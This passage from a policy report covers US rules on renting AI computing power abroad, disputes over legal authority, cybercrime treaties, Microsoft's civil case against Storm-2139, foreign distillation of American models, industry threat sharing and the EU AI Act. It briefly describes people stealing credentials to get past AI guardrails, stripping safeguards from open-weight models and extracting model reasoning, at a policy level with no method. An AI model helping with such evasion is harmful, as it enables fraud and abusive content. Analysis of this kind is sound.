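The limit is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive in a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 757 H100s need only about 1 megawatt, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

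The TPP limit caps how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long. For 16-bit operations, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training typically runs at well under half of this theoretical speed. At an assumed 40 per cent, the speed is 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text.

| Work | Size | Time at the limit |
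|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with one billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations | 23 minutes |
| Repeating the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million chip-hours | About 5 months |
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | About 11 years |

DeepSeek reported the chip-hours in the second row for its December 2024 model. It used 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100, so its cluster was about 2.7 times the limit. At the limit of 757 chips, the run would have taken five months instead of two. The reported chip-hours leave out earlier experiments, and a developer with only one cluster at the limit would have to choose between experimenting and training. The limit would slow the training of a model that size but not prevent it. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take too long to be practical, even if 8-bit arithmetic halved the time.

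Most misuse of an existing model needs far less computing power than the limit. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token it writes, which takes about 10¹¹ operations, and the chips reach only 10 per cent of their theoretical speed. A cluster at the limit could write 750,000 tokens a second, enough for 15,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A fraud operation or hacking group would need a small part of that. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is a kind of adaptation, so it also fits easily within the limit. The rule is aimed at companies that build or serve advanced models on a large scale, and will hardly affect a criminal who rents one server.

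The limit applies to the total computing power a data centre provides, not to each customer's share. Ten covered companies renting 100 H100s each from one operator would together exceed it, although none would come close alone. A company that rented smaller amounts from several unconnected operators might stay below the limit at each one. The company could run many copies of a model that way, but training one large model requires fast connections between the chips, and connecting the sites could make them count as "linked data centers".

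### The dispute over legal authority

BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale considers the new rule a significant exception to this advice and questions whether Congress gave BIS authority for all of it.

The rule is easier to defend when it covers shipments of chips. Sending a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a transfer of goods, and export law often makes such transfers depend on who will use the goods and for what. The rule is harder to defend when a data centre that already has its chips takes on a Chinese customer. BIS treats the change to a forbidden use as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips neither move nor change owner. The regulations define that term to include a change in an item's end use or end user, but a court would have to decide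 whether renting out time on a chip is such a change or merely the service that BIS previously did not restrict.

BIS also claims some rental was already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another covered country. BIS now says the rule always applied to chips for a data centre in a third country if such an entity was the data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

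The phrase "for an entity" can have that meaning, since someone can buy equipment for a customer who will never own it. But many companies built data centres on the opposite understanding, which is hard to explain if the meaning was clear in 2023. An article in the National Law Review mocks the claim as a surprise to much of the industry, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". If INF Tech was the main user of its Indonesian data centre, BIS could now say the supplier had needed a licence all along.

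A company that reports an old contract may get more lenient treatment, but it also gives BIS evidence of a violation under an interpretation that a court might reject. If the company says nothing and BIS's interpretation is right, it risks a harsher penalty.

BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act further weakens its position. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the government control remote access to technologies such as AI chips. BIS would have had less need for the bill if it already had that power. The best counterargument is that an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it has, because clear wording makes legal challenges less likely to succeed.

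### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses. If the Act lapses, its supporters would have to start again in the new Congress, unless its text had already passed as part of another bill.

A second bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with diversion. As introduced in May 2025, it would bar exports of advanced chips that lack a way of verifying their location, and it would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

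Legislators often attach measures that have stalled elsewhere to the annual defence bill, but the 2027 bill has been held up too. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its text on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. The technology provisions MeriTalk describes mostly concern the Defense Department's own systems. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two texts in mid-October, when the Senate's version had passed only in committee.

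### Early reactions

BIS predicts that the rule will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Existing providers have until February to get licences, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction is right. By early December 2026, the visible changes were mostly in how suppliers and governments behaved.

NVIDIA set up a committee to oversee export compliance and announced that neoclouds abroad would have to use Fleet Intelligence. It had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the rule, so the rule cannot be the only reason for its caution. But suppliers could once benefit from not asking who would rent the chips, and the presumption of knowledge now gives them a reason to ask, because a customer's refusal to say counts against the seller.

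Smaller data centres may have trouble meeting such demands. A large operator can employ people to trace who owns its customers, while a small one may turn away anyone with a Chinese shareholder. That would reduce prohibited use, but also lawful use by companies below the threshold.

The investment that data centres bring gives host countries a reason not to cooperate with enforcement, but BIS has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors could check one figure against the other. Under the earlier assumption, 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts, so if a site that claims to run that many uses only 3 megawatts, most of the chips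 are idle or somewhere else. Neither figure would show who was renting the chips.

### Chinese chips and licensed H200 sales

Restrictions on American chips also make Chinese alternatives more attractive. Huawei and other Chinese companies design AI chips, and a developer who is denied computing power in Malaysia may buy or rent those instead. The effect of the restrictions then depends on how many chips China can produce and how well they work with existing software. Part of the November rule is meant to limit the supply by making it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, but it cannot stop factories in China from producing them with equipment they already have.

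The effect on Chinese chip makers is hard to isolate. Their government was supporting them before the United States restricted exports, and the restrictions have since given them customers who might have preferred NVIDIA. Rising sales of Chinese chips after November 2026 could reflect substitution, better products or larger factories.

Meanwhile, the United States has made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some American chips directly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it should refuse applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers them case by case, subject to conditions on volume, testing and customer checks. The policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP, including the H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly used.

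Ten thousand licensed H200s would give a Chinese buyer about 158 million units of total processing performance (TPP), 13 times the level at which a foreign data centre now needs a licence to serve Chinese companies. The buyer would also own the chips, so nobody could cut off its access the way a data centre can cut off a tenant's.

Supporters of the sales can reply that the H200 is an older product, that licences let the government choose the buyers, and that Chinese developers who use NVIDIA's chips have less reason to adopt Huawei's. A licence does not guarantee delivery, because Chinese authorities have at times discouraged or blocked purchases of NVIDIA's chips. To judge the combined effect of the two policies, researchers would need to know how many H200s are delivered and how much rented computing power Chinese companies lose.

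## What legal and cooperative measures have achieved

An export rule or an account ban can block people's access to AI, but it leaves them free to try again. Arresting them or seizing their servers requires a court and, if they are abroad, usually another country's help.

### Evidence and suspects in another country

Suppose prosecutors in Virginia want the login records of a relay service that rents a server in Germany. They cannot order the German hosting company to hand the records over. Instead, the US Justice Department sends a mutual legal assistance request to its German counterpart, which checks it against German law and asks the local authorities to collect the records. This often takes months, and the company may have deleted the records by then.

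Extradition transfers a suspect to the country seeking to prosecute, but treaties generally require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and many states refuse to surrender their own citizens. Logging in with a stolen credential is a crime almost everywhere, but no state is likely to extradite anyone for opening a Claude account from Shanghai, which breaks Anthropic's terms.

The main treaty in this field is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004. Its members, about 80 states including the United States and most of Europe, must criminalize hacking and computer fraud and maintain a 24-hour contact point. One member can ask another to have a company preserve records for at least 60 days, which gives the first member time to submit a formal request for them. This reduces the risk of deletion, but investigators still have to wait for the records. China, Russia,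 Iran and Vietnam have not joined.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could connect some of the countries that the Budapest Convention leaves out. Its subjects include extradition, mutual legal assistance and the sharing of electronic evidence, according to SGGP's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention* reports that 72 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025 and that the total had reached 75 by April 2026. An October 2026 report in Russian state media, Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng*, quotes a Russian official who put the total at 95.

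Signing does not bind a country to the treaty. According to VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*, the convention takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it. Vietnam's ratification in April was only the third. In late September, Vietnam was still urging other countries to speed up, as Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026) reports. If the fortieth ratification came on the last day of 2026, the convention would take effect at the end of March 2027. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, and unless it joins, the treaty will give American prosecutors no new rights.

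Governments are already arguing about what to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Chinese and Russian proposals for a protocol with new offences. China's proposal would criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. It could also make technical support and payment providers liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services.

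The liability rule could apply to businesses that keep a relay or a fraud operation running. But its "should have known" standard might also cover an ordinary hosting company, and a government could use the false-information offence against its critics. The EU, Britain and others want evidence of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offences. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention can already cover crimes committed with AI, because its definitions do not depend on the technology used.

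Police cooperation produces arrests when the countries involved agree that something is a crime. Anjum and Abdalla cite an Interpol crackdown on cybercrime in Africa that led to 1,462 arrests and recovered more than $105 million. The crackdown concerned cybercrime in general, so it is only indirect evidence of what police could do about AI accounts.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A company can sometimes act faster through a civil court, as Microsoft did against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that members found customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models.

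Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that the group then sold access, along with instructions for making harmful content such as nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities. As in the ShinyHunters case, stricter identity checks would not have helped.

Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and in December sued ten people whose names it did not yet know, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The amended complaint, Microsoft (2025), includes claims under racketeering law and under Virginia law on interference with property and business relationships. Microsoft asked for damages and a court order to stop the group.

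The federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. A US court can often do this even when the owner is abroad, because the organisations that manage many internet addresses are in the United States. The registry for addresses ending in .com and .net, for example, is in Virginia. Microsoft says that the seizure disrupted the service and that some members began to blame one another.

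In February 2025, the company named four of the defendants. The Record reports that the company had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal proceedings.

| Where Microsoft located the person | Name made public | Obstacle to a US criminal trial |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes | No extradition treaty |
| Vietnam | Yes | No extradition treaty |
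| Hong Kong | Yes | United States suspended its extradition agreement in 2020 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Extradition possible, but a British court must approve it |
| Illinois | No | None across a border |
| Florida | No | None across a border |

When Microsoft announced the names, it reported no arrests and no damages paid by any of the six. The four named defendants had lost a website and been publicly identified. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to US and foreign police. They would have to bring any criminal charges, because a civil court cannot imprison anyone for computer crime.

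A foreign defendant who refuses to cooperate can lose a lawsuit and face few other consequences. Google sued the Russia-based operators of Glupteba, a network of hijacked computers. According to Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*, the operators took part in the case with no intention of obeying the court, and the court entered a default judgment against them for trying to mislead it. Google can show that ruling to hosting companies and registries, but it still needs Russia's help to collect money from people in Russia.

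Five months also passed between Microsoft's discovery and its lawsuit, which is a long time for an operation that runs on stolen credentials. Seizing a website works best against a group that sells to the public, because customers have to be able to find the group.

### Why distillers are hard to sue

Microsoft could accuse Storm-2139 of gaining access illegally. A company that pays for accounts under false names and trains a rival model on the answers is less clearly committing a crime, and the provider's most obvious complaint is breach of contract.

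The first difficulty is identifying the other party to that contract. If a relay service opened the account, the relay accepted the terms, and the developer that received the answers may never have agreed to any. The provider could accuse the developer of encouraging the breach, but it would need evidence of the developer's arrangement with the relay.

A US judgment would then have to be enforced where the developer has its money. Chinese courts have recognised some American judgments but can refuse, and a developer with no office, bank account or important customers in the United States has little to lose by ignoring the case. An arbitration award would be easier to enforce, because China and the United States both belong to a treaty on recognising such awards. But an award normally binds only those who agreed to arbitrate, so the provider would have to pursue the relay rather than the developer.

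Other laws have gaps too. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that US authorities have trouble prosecuting people overseas for computer fraud. Under trade-secret law, a provider would struggle to prove that particular answers gave a rival model its abilities. US law also allows reverse engineering of a product obtained honestly, so the provider would have to show that the developer got the answers by deception. The use of false names would help prove deception, but a developer that bought records from a data vendor could say it deceived nobody.

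### The White House memo and what followed

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on foreign distillation of American models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, the memorandum commits the government to share information with AI companies about the methods and organisations involved, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

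The memo could fill a gap in detection, since intelligence agencies may know who is behind a set of accounts when the provider does not. But it imposes no penalty. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, criticizes the memo in *AI Distillation Attacks* for lacking a specific accountability mechanism and for not connecting distillation with access to chips.

A bill in Congress would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the same week, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes how it would work:

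- Within 180 days, the government would identify the companies that had extracted capabilities from US models and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
- It would publish a list of attackers and report to Congress each year for three years.
- Officials would vote on whether to add the companies, and some of their majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List.
- The president could freeze their property under US control but would not have to.

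Just Security defends this discretion as a source of leverage, because the president could offer not to impose sanctions if a company stopped. But it also makes it easy for the president to do nothing. The bill's more certain benefit would be requiring the government to report what part distillation plays in each company's development, which outsiders cannot tell from the exchange counts that Anthropic has published.

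The bill's definition of distillation has been criticized for relying too much on breach of a provider's terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on these concerns, describes the objection that terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect widen a federal offence by editing its terms. The report also describes a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The first requirement would exclude researchers who break a minor rule, and the second would make the list harder to dismiss as a record of accusations by competitors.

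The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. It faces the same January deadline as the chip bills. A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was introduced in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

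The United States did penalize Chinese AI businesses in autumn 2026, but on other grounds. The October sanctions on five entities concerned the documents that Ding took from Google. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (26 October 2026) describes an order to remove DeepSeek's products, and tools built on its open code, from civilian federal systems because of the risk that users' data would reach the Chinese government. The November action against Megaspeed concerned chips.

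Political caution had already delayed the listing of DeepSeek. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of US agencies had approved the listing, but that the administration was waiting to avoid friction with Beijing.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless in April, and its embassy in Washington said China attaches great importance to intellectual property. After the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

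A week later, the ministry published draft rules for protecting Chinese trade secrets. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) of 2 November, the rules would let the ministry stop a foreign organisation from investing in China or trading with it, and bar the organisation's staff from the country. The ministry could act on a "real threat" to China's interests before any harm had occurred. An American company that takes action against a Chinese rival may therefore have to consider the risk to its own business in China.

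Distillation seems to have become harder in 2026, but the companies' safeguards may be the reason. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report of 26 November in The Business Times, cites an unnamed person who said that better safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Z.ai had planned to release the roughly three-trillion-parameter model that month. According to the report, safeguards also slowed Moonshot.

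This is some of the first evidence from the Chinese side that anti-distillation measures work, though it comes from anonymous sources and the model could have been delayed for other reasons. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that same week, so the delay did not stop its progress. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation, or training on other models' answers, to have an effect sooner than restrictions on rented chips, because developers use distillation in the later stages of training, which produce updates to existing models. He expects the chip restrictions to matter more for new flagship models, whose initial training needs the most computing power.

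### What AI companies tell one another

When one provider bans a distiller or a fraudster, others may still be serving the same people. Several large American developers now exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026 published in Hindustan Times, says that the three companies share information there to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

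The useful information that providers share is mostly technical and includes network addresses, patterns that reveal a group of fraudulent accounts, and new ways of extracting a model's reasoning. A second provider can use it to look for the group before it has sent millions of requests. Sharing works across borders because it depends on where the providers are, not where the user is. But it covers only companies that take part, and an open-weight model on a private machine has no provider to act on a warning.

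Competition law makes the companies cautious about sharing information, because rivals that meet to discuss customers could also divide the market or fix prices. US courts judge most kinds of cooperation by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, and Just Security expects narrow security sharing to pass that test. But Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the rules was limiting what the companies shared. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, adds that US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

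In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set a precedent in cybersecurity by stating that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department was considering updated guidance in autumn 2026. Officials were less willing to grant AI companies an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new ones.

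His suspicion is more convincing when companies coordinate their products than when they share information about accounts. Telling a rival that 200 accounts share a payment card gives neither company control over the market, but agreeing on how strictly their models should refuse requests, or when to release them, affects what customers can buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question of coordinated release to a panel of contributors in November, which suggests that it remains unsettled.

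This limit matters for distillation. When Claude's safeguards hindered Zhipu, the company moved mainly to another American model that it considered less protected. Sharing account details would not have prevented this if Zhipu used new accounts. A common minimum standard for safeguards might have, but competition lawyers examine that kind of agreement most closely.

Privacy law limits which details companies can exchange. In the EU, network addresses and payment details generally count as personal data. A company needs a legal reason to share them, such as preventing fraud, and should share no more than the purpose requires. Companies sometimes exchange a hash of a card number instead, which is a scrambled version that is always the same for the same number. This lets them find matches without revealing the number itself.

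A simple hash gives a card number little protection. On a typical 16-digit card, the first eight digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the rest. That leaves seven unknown digits for each issuer prefix, or ten million possibilities. An ordinary computer can hash all of them within seconds and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but the companies that hold the key can still do it. Other cryptographic methods can find matches without a shared key, but they are more complicated to run.

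Sharing ban lists also spreads mistakes. If a provider wrongly bans 1,200 people and three other providers act on its list without checking, those people could lose four services and would have to appeal to each company separately. Each provider should treat another provider's warning as a reason to investigate, which takes longer than copying the ban.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign providers

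Warnings between companies are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act can compel a developer to act, even one in California or Beijing, because it applies to anyone who puts an AI model on the EU market. A developer outside the EU must generally first appoint a representative inside it, whom the authorities can contact.

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about four times what the 1,000 rented chips in the earlier example could perform in 30 days. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, which may be important for models that are trained efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter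 per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. The cybersecurity duty addresses theft and applies wherever the developer's servers are. An official code of practice explains these duties in more detail, and companies that sign it must protect their models against at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Like the abandoned US rule on exporting weights, the code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one anybody can already download.

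The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and order developers to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the powers do not yet cover every model in use.

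The Commission's power over a developer depends on whether that developer wants European customers. A company that earns billions in Europe will take seriously a threat to have its model withdrawn from the market, but a Chinese developer that offers its weights free and has no European business might not. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not from those for models with systemic risk.

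The Act also places no duties on people who use a chatbot for personal purposes, though businesses that use AI systems have some. It does not require providers to verify every customer's passport or to block particular countries. If a fraudster uses Claude through a relay, the Commission can ask whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate, but the police still have to find the fraudster.

### Cooperation between governments

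To regulate AI models, governments need a way to measure what the models can do. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, set up an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. It has run joint tests so that institutes in different countries can get comparable results. The British and American bodies also work together directly, for example on an assessment of Kimi K3.

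The network helps governments decide which models need protection and estimate how long they have before open-weight models catch up. It has no power over companies and cannot ban an account or inspect a data centre. China was not a founding member, although Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models.

Allied export rules fill a different gap in enforcement. Even where American rules cover the chips, American officials need the local government's permission to enter a data centre in another country. That government may have no reason to give it if its own law permits what the data centre is doing. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export advanced American AI chips or ship them through the country. Malaysian customs officers could then stop a shipment under Malaysian law.

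Governments have found it easier to align their export controls on chipmaking machines, because very few countries produce them. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on these machines in 2023, after pressure from the United States. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the long-standing forum for coordinating export controls, is less useful here because it decides by consensus and Russia, as a member, can block decisions.

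Rented computing power will be a harder test of legal and cooperative measures. Moonshot relies on overseas providers and, The Business Times reports, has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe. The American rule of November 2026 also applies to European data centres that receive controlled chips and exceed the threshold. But if no European law forbids the rental, local inspectors have little basis for investigating it, and BIS would have to rely on chip suppliers and what the data centres choose to tell it.

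Cooperation with China has barely begun. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could let one government warn the other about a dangerous failure or ask whether an attack was deliberate, but it does not oblige either government to hand over evidence or suspects.

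The following two months brought the sanctions connected with Ding, the DeepSeek removal order, China's draft countermeasures, the rule on rented computing power and the Megaspeed listing. Announcing a dialogue evidently did not stop either government from acting against the other's companies.

### Does rivalry get in the way of policing?

Critics of controls aimed at China can argue that the controls damage the cooperation needed against people whom both governments consider dangerous. A relay operator in Shenzhen may serve a fraudster in Europe, and Chinese police could question that operator far more easily than anyone else could. The police are less likely to help a government that is trying to slow their country's AI industry. They may also suspect that a request for a relay's records is meant to find out which Chinese companies use it.

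China appears to treat police cooperation as something it can withdraw. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended cooperation with the United States on criminal legal assistance, cross-border crime and illegal drugs. Washington's reluctance to list DeepSeek suggests that American officials also expect restrictions to harm diplomatic relations.

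The best counterargument is that, in the same history, chip controls neither caused the suspension nor prevented later cooperation. The suspension was over Taiwan and came two months before the United States introduced its main chip controls. In November 2023, a month after Washington had tightened those controls, the two countries agreed to resume work against drugs. The incident channel followed in 2026 with chip restrictions still in force. China has its own reasons to fight fraud and terrorism, and it can do so while opposing American export policy.

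Defenders of the controls can add that dropping them would not guarantee help. Chinese authorities had little interest in policing resold Claude accounts even when American restrictions were looser. On this evidence, controls probably make some cooperation slower or more expensive but do not rule it out.

The objection is stronger against poorly explained controls than against controls in general. If the United States asks for help with a fraudster and supplies evidence of the fraud, China can assist without accepting any claim about distillation or chips. Chinese officials have good reason to refuse a request about an account "linked to China" that may belong to a criminal, a student or a rival developer. American providers could make requests easier to grant by sorting banned accounts by harm and passing the fraud cases to the police separately from the distillation cases.
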